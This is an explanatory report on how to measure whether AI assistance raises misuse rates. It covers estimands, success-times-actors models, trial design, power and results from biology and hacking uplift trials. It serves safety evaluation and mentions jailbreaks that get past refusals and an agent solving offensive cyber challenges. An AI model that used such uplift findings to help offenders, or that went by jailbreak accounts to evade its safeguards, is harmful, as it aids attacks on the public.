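# Estimating whether AI assistance raises real-world misuse rates

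## What a misuse rate is and which comparison to make

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write emails, fix computer code and explain laboratory methods, and some of their users intend harm. Research on misuse rates tries to find out how much more often, if at all, fraud, hacking, biological attacks and other deliberate harms happen because offenders have AI. Companies need an answer when they decide whether to release a new model and with what safeguards. Governments need one too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

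Researchers can study whether AI assistance raises misuse rates in three ways. They can run a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, and compare the results. They can collect records of real incidents, such as complaints to the police or the accounts that AI companies ban. Or they can build a simulation that multiplies estimates of how many offenders there are, how often they try and how often they succeed to get a yearly number of attacks. These studies often report numbers that look alike but measure different things.

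A misuse rate is the number of deliberate harmful acts of a given kind per year in a given population, such as successful email frauds against British pensioners in 2026. AI's effect on that rate is the difference between the actual rate and the rate at which the same people would have committed those acts over the same period without the AI. Nobody can observe this second rate, which statisticians call the counterfactual, so every method in the field is a way of estimating it.

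### AI in an attack and AI as its cause

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the American public, counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of losses.

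This count covers crimes in which somebody mentioned AI, so it doesn't measure how many crimes AI added. A fraudster who had a chatbot write the message might otherwise have copied an old one and taken the same money from the same victim. The count probably also misses cases, because many victims cannot tell that a fraudster used AI. The chance that anyone notices, called the detection probability, is a separate difficulty.

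Single cases raise the same doubt. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for writing phishing emails, messages that trick the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities, and the group showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence. OpenAI concluded that the operators were mostly after "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and gained no new offensive capability. The company has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and it could see clearly only what the group did on its own platform. Still, given its targets, the group would probably have sent phishing emails without ChatGPT, though perhaps fewer of them and with more mistakes in the Japanese.

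Suppose a man sends fraud emails for a living and starts to use AI in March. Uplift is the change in his performance that access to the AI causes, for instance from 2 victims per hundred emails to 3. A confounder is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the difference. If criminals also leaked a bank's customer list in March, the leak alone might account for the extra victims.

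Confounders matter just as much in national figures. According to PPC Land, total reported losses rose 26%, or roughly $4.3 billion, from 2024 to 2025. Losses in complaints that mention AI would explain only about a fifth of that rise, even if AI caused all of them and there had been none the year before. Either AI played an unnoticed part in many other complaints or most of the increase has another cause, and we can't tell which from the totals.

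The word "uplift" is contested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement, when AI may also make no difference or hinder people, and because organisations use it inconsistently. OpenAI, for example, has applied it to gains from one model version to the next. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as what a person can do with an AI model beyond what conventional tools already allow. In this report, uplift can be positive, zero or negative, and it has little meaning without a stated baseline.

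An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate: whose behaviour, which AI, which outcome, compared with what, over what time. Regulators of drug trials formalised the idea in 2019. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, lists five parts of an estimand: the population, the treatment groups, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a ratio or a difference) and how to handle events after the trial begins, such as a patient stopping the drug. In an AI study, the equivalent events are participants ignoring the AI or the AI refusing their requests. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* stresses that the comparison has to concern the same people under different conditions.

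*Principles and Guidelines* suggests testing a claim by trying to fit all of it into one sentence. With invented numbers, the sentence might read: among adults with no experience of fraud, four weeks' access to one named chatbot, with its safeguards on, raised the share of test recipients who clicked a link from 2% to 3%, compared with web search alone. A claim that doesn't fit into such a sentence usually goes beyond what the study supports.

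### Three factors

The yearly number of harmful acts breaks down into a simple product:

successful harmful acts per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this breakdown to misuse, then multiplies by the damage per success to get yearly harm. A misuse rate leaves out how much damage each act does, so it can stay the same while that damage grows. The paper estimates actors and attempts separately because AI may give more people a reason to attack and may also let each attacker work faster.

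The following figures are invented.

| Situation | Actors | Attempts per actor | Success | Acts per year | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 200 | 1.0 |
| AI raises success | 1,000 | 10 | 3% | 300 | 1.5 |
| AI also draws in 20% more actors | 1,200 | 10 | 3% | 360 | 1.8 |
| The same, but newcomers succeed less often | 1,000 old, 200 new | 10 | 3% old, 1% new | 320 | 1.6 |
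| AI doubles attempts but lowers quality | 1,000 | 20 | 1.5% | 300 | 1.5 |

The rate ratio is the misuse rate with AI divided by the misuse rate without it. In the third row it is 1.8, the product of a 1.5-fold rise in success and a 1.2-fold rise in actors. The fourth row shows that this multiplication holds only if the people AI draws in are as capable as those already there. The last row is the most likely to mislead. Each attempt has become less likely to succeed, so a study of success alone would report that AI hinders offenders, even though the number of victims has risen by half.

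Trials mostly measure the success factor. The researchers recruit the participants and usually decide how many attempts each one gets, so a trial doesn't measure how many people would attempt a crime or how often. Its natural result is a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, which is 1.5 in both the second and third rows.

Incident records capture only part of the total, which is the product of all three factors, and they don't directly show which factor changed. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI-related incidents too scarce at present for robust quantitative analysis. That leaves simulation, which covers every factor but requires assuming a value for each. In the nine cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), no single factor accounted for most of AI's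 effect, which suggests that measuring success alone would miss much of it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model that combines an input a trial could measure with one that must be assumed. A trial could measure the share of science graduates able to complete a difficult piece of laboratory work with AI's help. The model also needs the share of those able to do it who would want to. Righetti puts this at about three in a hundred million per year without AI and six in a hundred million with it, and no trial could check either number.

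### One experiment, two correct answers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 volunteers, mostly around universities, whom they had split at random into four groups. A generic spam-style email got 12% of its recipients to click a link. An email by human experts got 54%, and emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself also got 54%. (With a person checking the AI's work, the figure was 56%.)

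The 54% rate with AI is 4.5 times the 12% rate for the generic email and equal to the rate for the experts' emails. Both comparisons are correct, but the first applies to a fraudster who would otherwise have sent bulk spam, and the second to one who would have written a careful email by hand. With about 25 people in each group, 12% is only three people, so neither ratio is precise. Microsoft (2025), in a summary of its Digital Defence Report, printed the same two percentages as a "4.5× increase" over "standard attempts" without the expert figure, so a reader of that page can't tell that an equally reasonable baseline shows no increase.

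AI could help skilled fraudsters even if the ratio is 1.0. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the AI system tailored a message to each person, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. If so, the effect on experts would be in the number of attempts, which the click rates do not measure.

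### The choices that fix the estimand

The choice between a ratio and a difference can determine which group appears to be the greater concern. Righetti assumes that a capable AI tutor would raise the share of people able to do the laboratory work from 1% to 11% among science graduates, and from 20% to 40% among biologists with laboratory doctorates. The graduates' share rises more as a ratio (11-fold against 2-fold), but the biologists' share rises more in percentage points (20 against 10).

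Cybercrime may show the opposite pattern. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied posts from underground hacking forums and found that coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, while beginners did better with ready-made scripts. A likely reason is that beginner hackers can get working tools from other criminals, while beginners in a laboratory have nothing comparable. An average over all users would hide these differences between skill levels and fields.

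A company about to release a model may ask how much that model would add to misuse while its rivals' models remain available. A legislature may want to know how much AI as a whole has added. Suppose five equally capable models are on the market and together have doubled the misuse rate. Removing any one of them would change nothing, because offenders would use the other four, so each company could truthfully report that its model had no effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different points in one operation, and Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI's risk assessments take other companies' behaviour into account under the name "marginal risk".

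*Safeguards on or off.* A test with safeguards on estimates what the released product adds, while a test with them off estimates what the model could add if someone got around them. Hughes and colleagues found forum users increasingly frustrated with jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals, because most stopped working within days. Real conditions therefore lie somewhere between on and off and shift from week to week. Anterola and colleagues account for release conditions by applying a multiplier to harm. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. They set the multipliers by their own judgement, and these have the weakest evidence of any input to their cyber model.

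The baseline for comparison is usually no AI at all, web search, or last year's models. Suppose the success rate is 2% without AI, 2.5% with last year's model and 3% with the new one. The new model's ratio is 1.5 relative to no AI, which measures AI's whole contribution so far, and 1.2 relative to last year's model, which measures what this release adds. Web search used to be a fair stand-in for "no AI", but it is now a poor one because search engines include AI answers and many web pages are AI-written. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) mentions one workaround, a control group limited to "2023 level online resources", but warns that such a baseline is hard to simulate accurately. Participants may also secretly use AI, which is a problem for trial design.

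Company policies often don't specify a baseline. Anterola and colleagues compared three leading developers' cyber thresholds, which are the levels of capability at which a company promises extra safeguards. Google DeepMind specified a comparison with a world "without generative AI". OpenAI specified no baseline for its two thresholds, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

A misuse rate can be gross or net of defence, since AI also helps the people under attack. Heiding and colleagues had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 381 emails, and it caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails without flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. If every inbox had a filter that good, about three of every hundred AI-written phishing emails would arrive, and at a 54% click rate they would yield one or two clicks. Generic emails would yield 12 clicks per hundred in a world with neither the AI writer nor the AI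 filter. AI therefore gives attackers a gross advantage of 4.5-fold, but net of defence it would cut successful phishing by almost nine tenths. This is a best case, because 18 legitimate emails are far too few to show that the filter would leave ordinary mail alone, and Heiding and colleagues expect AI to strengthen attackers' incentives much more than it helps defenders. But a regulator who cares about the number of victims needs the net figure, and a trial that measures only attackers cannot provide it.

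A study can estimate misuse by today's users or by later users, who will be better with the tools because they have had more practice. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to specify in advance how much training participants have with the model, what extra software surrounds it, whether anyone has fine-tuned it for the task, and whether users get repeated sessions to learn. A study of first-time users over one afternoon may describe this month's offenders accurately but not next year's. For open-weight models, the later users are the ones who matter, because a developer cannot recall the weights after release.

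### Substitution

Much AI use by offenders may replace something they were already doing. Hughes and colleagues used a collection of more than 100 million posts from hacking forums and chat channels, spanning 15 years, and found that chatbots were replacing web searches, cheat sheets and code copied from other people, mostly for routine programming. An offender who only switches tools changes none of the three factors. Suppose there are 200 successful frauds a year, and offenders start using AI in 150 of them while the total stays at 200. AI is then used in 75% of the frauds, but the rate ratio is 1.0.

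This may not describe cybercrime as a whole. Forum posts show only what people choose to write about, and Hughes and colleagues concede that the most effective AI users may have reasons to keep quiet. They argue, however, that sellers of criminal tools would surely advertise real gains if they had them. The study excludes organised crime groups and states, and the posts it quotes run only to the end of 2025, so they describe the coding tools of that time. It also found that AI was already changing parts of the business, chiefly social media bots, some romance scams and the manipulation of search rankings, all of which were heavily automated beforehand.

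AI-assisted misuse seldom only replaces misuse that would have happened without AI. A fraudster who saves an hour a day by switching to AI may use that hour to make 12 attempts for every 10 they made before, which raises the misuse rate by 20% with no change in skill. Offenders can also switch crimes. If someone gives up telephone fraud for AI-written email fraud, the rate of email fraud rises but the overall fraud rate doesn't, so the definition of the rate should specify the kind of act.

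### Whether uplift means anything without a risk model

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) conclude that uplift "is not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize as a measurement" unless the researcher first writes down a threat model: who the actor is, what he wants and what resources he has. Their pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States compared novices using ChatGPT and the internet with novices using the internet alone.

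In their first example, a lone, unskilled actor with poor materials and no new equipment wants to cause a public disturbance. This actor only needs to get a procedure to work, so the natural measure is success or failure within a set time. In their second example, an actor who wants to harm particular people may need a minimum quantity of a purified product, so the natural measure is the yield of a harmless substitute. The same AI could help a great deal by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

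The objection rules out unqualified statements such as "this model gives 1.5-fold uplift". It does not show that uplift is impossible to measure, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim that it does. Specifying the actor, outcome and baseline in the estimand meets most of their demands. A harder problem is that there are many possible estimands. For cyber attacks alone, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations of actor, target and attack type in their methodology paper, which they narrow to a short list by asking which have happened before and which are plausible. Any single figure for AI's effect on hacking depends on which combinations are selected, and one trial can test perhaps one or two.

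## Designing a randomised trial of AI assistance

Once researchers have chosen one kind of actor, one outcome and one baseline, a randomised trial is the most direct way to measure what AI adds to performance. They randomly assign participants to work with the AI (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm).

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Suppose an AI model has no effect on success at a hacking task, which programmers complete 20% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time. Among those who choose to use the AI, 40% can program, against 10% of those who don't. The AI users will succeed 11% of the time and the others 6.5%, so the AI will seem to raise success 1.7-fold. If the AI is instead assigned at random, each arm ends up with about the same share of programmers and the false effect disappears. Random assignment also roughly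 balances ambition, patience and every other trait, including those nobody measured.

The arms will still differ a little by chance, especially in small trials. For AI trials with fewer than 500 participants, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends first measuring people's skill with AI and knowledge of the subject, then randomising within groups of similar people. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial with 40 penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. The researchers paired testers with similar experience and randomly chose which of each pair got the AI.

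Randomisation can't protect a comparison from bias that arises after people are assigned to an arm. If the weakest people in one arm drop out and researchers leave them out of the results, that arm will look better than it was. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in their assigned arm, whether or not they finished or used the AI.

### From participants to preregistration

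*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The trial's design illustrates what each decision in planning such a study involves.

Researchers can't recruit actual terrorists, so they recruit people who resemble them in some relevant way. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 beginners around Boston, mostly undergraduates, defining beginners as adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns against relying on an AI company's own staff, who may have more technical skill than many offenders. A trial can also compare skill levels. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this with 157 people in a hacking trial for the UK's AI Security Institute,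 reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. But finding out whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants as finding out whether it helps at all, according to *Principles and Guidelines*.

The next design choice is what each arm can use. Hong and colleagues gave both arms internet access and gave the AI arm the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so its results describe AI with safeguards at least partly working. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that both arms should have the same interface apart from the AI, because a better-designed interface might help people by itself.

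The proxy task must be safe but require the same skills as the harmful one. Hong and colleagues chose five laboratory tasks that model parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, kept the tasks disconnected from one another, and gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether scores on a proxy predict scores on similar safe tasks, and propose that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in those scores. That is a low threshold, since a proxy could meet it and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

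Serious offenders may be highly motivated, so *STREAM* recommends paying participants a decent hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones. However, bonuses also give the control arm a reason to cheat. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on biology problems at a computer. They paid most participants doing written tasks by the hour, with no bonus, and argue that this left those participants little reason to break the rules.

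*Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing a single primary outcome in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever of several outcomes looks best. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks. That is close to what an attacker needs, but few beginners may manage it, so the team also set a milestone within each task.

Their trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest tasks. A long trial gives people time to learn, as a determined offender would, but it also gives them more opportunities to cheat, and the models are more likely to change during the trial.

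Participants know whether they are using AI, and no placebo for it exists, but the people scoring the results don't need to know who used it. In the laboratory trial, two couriers with no part in the scoring collected samples labelled only with a code and mixed the two arms' samples together. Written work is harder to disguise, because scorers may recognise an AI's style. Blind scoring also does not correct for participants trying harder because they expect the AI to help.

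Researchers preregister the trial by filing the hypothesis, outcome and analysis before they see the results. Hong and colleagues filed their main plan before the trial and a detailed statistical plan during it. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They disclosed the change and made it before learning who had been in which arm, so they could not have chosen it to favour the AI.

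### The case for a third arm

Comparing people with and without AI doesn't show how much of the work the AI did, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI attempts the task alone. Suppose people succeed 20% of the time alone and 60% with AI, while the AI succeeds 80% of the time by itself. A two-arm trial would show a threefold improvement but not that the AI does better without the users, and an offender who noticed this would leave the whole task to the AI.

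Zhang and colleagues found that AI models alone often outscored the beginners using them. The gap was wider in hacking. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges from the hacking trial to Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out many steps without being told each one. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, including some that people with AI chatbots had almost never solved in eight hours. The agent also used newer models than the participants had, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using an agent. Either way, AI could already outperform the trial's participants before RAND, the research institute that ran the trial, published the results in May 2026.

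Agents don't always do so well alone. In *Beyond Automation*, the agent failed to get into any machine on the internal network without human help. Researchers can't know beforehand whether people will improve the AI's results or worsen them, which is a good reason to include all three conditions.

An AI-alone arm costs little to run, but researchers need to describe it carefully. Ten runs of one model show how much that model's results vary, and researchers shouldn't count them as ten participants. The amount of human help also varies. Someone has to write the instructions, and in the RAND tests a person also stepped in when a process got stuck.

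### The uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

If performance is a success rate, U is the risk ratio. In the example above, AI raises success from 20% to 60%, so U is 3. To see whether people and AI work well together, Vaccaro and colleagues instead divide the combination's performance by that of whichever does better alone. That gives 60/80, or 0.75, and any value below 1 means the combination does worse than that one alone.

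U depends heavily on how hard the task is. If half of the control arm succeeds, U can't exceed 2 however good the AI is, so an easy task hides uplift. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, U's denominator is zero, so it has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before. They say it deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

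The flag makes sense if people cannot do the task without AI, but a trial includes only a sample of them. If none of 75 controls succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. A single success among 75 people with AI would then make U infinite, even though a lone success would be equally likely in either arm if the AI had no effect. With arms of this size and no successes among controls, the difference is statistically significant at the usual two-sided 5% level only if at least six people with AI succeed. Researchers who report an infinite U should therefore also give the difference in success rates in percentage points, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data).

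### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two arms of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed:

n per arm = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a doubling from 6% to 12%:

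n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.06² ≈ 353

The trial needs about 350 people per arm, or 700 in all. The same formula gives these approximate numbers for other cases:

| Success without and with AI | Significance level | Power | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 5% | 80% | 80 |
| 6% and 12% | 5% | 80% | 350 |
| 6% and 12% | 5% | 95% | 585 |
| 6% and 12% | 0.5% | 80% | 600 |
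| 6% and 12% | 0.5% | 95% | 890 |
| 6% and 30% | 5% | 95% | 60 |
| 1% and 2% | 5% | 80% | 2,300 |

The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on the baseline success rate, which researchers have to guess before they start. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each. Only 6.6% of the control arm completed them. They later calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which at that baseline is roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%. Other trials have been smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial with eight people and an Anthropic trial that divided 30 experts among three arms.

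Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They would plan for the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a fivefold increase from a 6% baseline takes only about 60 people per arm, but a trial of this size would have about one chance in five of detecting a doubling. Doubling the success rate of a common crime such as fraud would surely matter, so a fivefold threshold seems too high for such crimes.

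*Principles and Guidelines* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms, which could set bad precedents in a young field, and recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims. With 350 people per arm, that would cut the power to detect a doubling from 80% to about 50%. For a decision on releasing a model, Vaccaro and colleagues' priority looks right to the extent that missing a real effect is the worse mistake. Meeting both standards would take 890 people per arm.

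A large trial can still mislead if readers take "no significant difference" to mean "no effect". Suppose 21 of 350 people succeed in each arm, so the ratio of success rates is 1.0. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so AI might still raise the success rate by more than half. With 75 people per arm and five successes in each, the upper limit is about 2.7.

An equivalence test addresses this problem. Researchers decide how large an effect would matter, then test whether they can rule out effects of that size in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% interval lies within the chosen limits. If only a halving or a doubling would matter, the 700-person trial passes and the 150-person trial fails. The larger trial would also fail if a 1.5-fold increase mattered.

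### What goes wrong and what the remedies cost

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials and similar studies of AI assistance. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Studies that measure a score can often use fewer participants than studies that measure success or failure. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

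Controls who use AI at home, or read the AI summary at the top of a search page, make AI look less useful than it is. If a fifth of controls gain AI's full benefit, the control group's success rate rises from 6% to 7.2%, and the trial needs about 590 people per arm instead of 350. Browsing logs and exit surveys can reveal this AI use. Hong and colleagues tried to prevent it by lending participants laptops and phones, blocking AI on both the devices and the network, and banning study at home. Four of the 76 controls still admitted to occasional AI use. Such restrictions require equipment and a supervised site, and they make the setting less like an offender's own room.

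Some interviewees recommended an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. But if the most determined control participants are the ones who cheat, excluding them weakens the control arm and exaggerates AI's effect. The main analysis should therefore remain intention-to-treat.

A model can also change during a trial without changing its name. One interviewee saw "a lot more refusals from the same exact model". Such an update appears in the logs as a sudden shift in refusals or answer quality. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available, but researchers then depend on the company's cooperation and may end up with results for an obsolete model. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, including GPT-5 about six weeks into the trial. Paskov and colleagues consider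 a change acceptable if it reaches the whole AI arm at once, though the trial then measures the effect of a changing set of tools.

Participants who know each other may swap tips, which passes the AI's advice to the control arm. The same wording or odd mistake in both arms is a warning sign. Putting the arms in separate rooms helps, though one room may have worse equipment. Researchers can also randomise whole classes or teams, but they need more people because members of a group tend to resemble each other. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 between members' results, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, from 350 to 490 per arm.

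People differ in their skill with AI, and this affects how they use it. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI before randomisation. Training both arms is wise, because a course for the AI arm alone might also teach those participants some biology. But trained participants do not represent untrained offenders, and Hong and colleagues suspect that even their course was too short to show what skilled users could do.

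Low motivation and an overly hard task produce similar results, since few people succeed in either arm. Records of idle time and early departures help to tell the two apart. Bonuses are the obvious way to raise motivation, but they are expensive and make cheating more tempting. *Principles and Guidelines* also treats extra effort by people with AI as something to separate from the AI's own contribution. In a study of misuse, this separation may leave out part of AI's effect. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue, and an offender who keeps going because of AI is more dangerous as a result.

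When few people finish a task, researchers are tempted to look for partial progress and report whichever measure shows a difference. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level. Readers can catch such selective reporting by comparing the paper with its preregistration. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting milestones beforehand, but they have to guess where people will get stuck. Hong and colleagues placed their milestones rather late in each task, so the milestones provided little information about early progress. The team later added a finer analysis of 22 steps. Such an analysis can suggest what to test next, but it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had chosen in advance. A larger pilot would have helped them place the milestones, but it would have taken more time and participants.

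### What researchers may not test or publish

An ethics board will not let researchers ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, defraud strangers or break into a hospital's network. Participants must also give informed consent, so they know they are in a study and won't be punished for trying. A trial therefore can't test whether AI makes someone more willing to commit a crime, or whether an offender would carry on despite the risk of arrest. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their trial can't show whether AI helps with either.

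*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to share their data, instructions and AI prompts, and suggests offering the control arm access to the AI afterwards. Both need restrictions when the trial concerns weapons and the AI has no safeguards. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

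*STREAM* is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of AI models without human participants, and it gives only provisional advice on trials with people. It recommends leaving dangerous details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which adds its own statement. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that these institutes host a restricted register where experts review trial plans before data collection begins.

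Secrecy makes trials harder to judge. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that company reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week to do the task. For commercial or security reasons, practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed. If trials that find large effects are the most likely to stay secret, the published trials will make AI look less helpful to offenders than it is.

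## What the trials in biology and cybersecurity found

Published trials of AI assistance have mostly tested beginners, using models from 2025 or earlier. In the four trials below, people attempted the work themselves, with or without AI.

| Trial | Participants and work | Main AI models | Time allowed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners in a laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | About 3 days per attempt, two attempts | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |
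| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners, biology at a computer | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | Up to 13 hours per task | Just over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners in a laboratory | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 | 8 weeks | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 beginners and technical people, hacking | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 8 hours | On the easiest challenge, AI added 18 percentage points for beginners and 5 for technical people |

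### Eight weeks in the laboratory

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 people without it completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.38.

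The separate tasks look better for AI. The nonprofit that ran the trial gives the pass rates in a plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
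| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, though it just missed statistical significance on a one-sided test for a benefit from AI (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, so randomisation no longer fully ensures that the two groups are comparable.

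### How 0.79 and 1.42 can both be right

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were similar but not identical. The model moves each task's estimate towards the average, most strongly for the tasks with the least data, and accounts for some participants being better than others at every task.

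Pooling gave a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a "typical" task of the same kind that was not in the trial (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model's assumptions hold, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, and the probability that AI helps at all is 78% for the core sequence and 86% for the typical task.

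The two headline figures are compatible, because 1.42 lies well inside the interval around 0.79. They also measure different things. The 0.79 is a ratio for finishing three tasks and is based on only nine people who succeeded, while the 1.42 is a ratio for passing one task and is based on roughly 280 passes.

The pooled figure depends on how one averages. Adding up the five tasks gives a pass rate of about 39% with AI and 34% without, a ratio of only 1.15. The two easiest tasks supply most of those passes, and they leave AI little room to help because when 78% of controls pass, the ratio can't exceed 1.28. The researchers had not planned the pooling in advance, which makes the pooled figure weaker evidence, although several versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar estimates.

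Hong and colleagues then split the four tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more people in the AI arm than in the control arm completed the step. (Active Site counts 17 steps in its summary, with AI ahead at 16.) These steps aren't independent, because the same people take them in order, and an arm that gets ahead at the start of a task tends to stay ahead. The researchers' analysis of progress allows for this, and puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. That suggests some benefit, but it is much weaker evidence than if the steps were independent, in which case a result this lopsided in AI's favour would occur about once in 180,000 trials if AI made no difference.

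### What the laboratory trial rules out

The trial makes a fivefold increase in the rate of completing the core sequence from AI assistance very unlikely for these participants and models, but it can't rule out a doubling or a decrease.

A standard calculation from the nine successes gives an upper limit of about 7 percentage points for AI's benefit. The researchers had planned for a rise of 22 points, or 2.1-fold. The result excludes a 22-point rise, but so few controls finished that it doesn't exclude a 2.1-fold increase.

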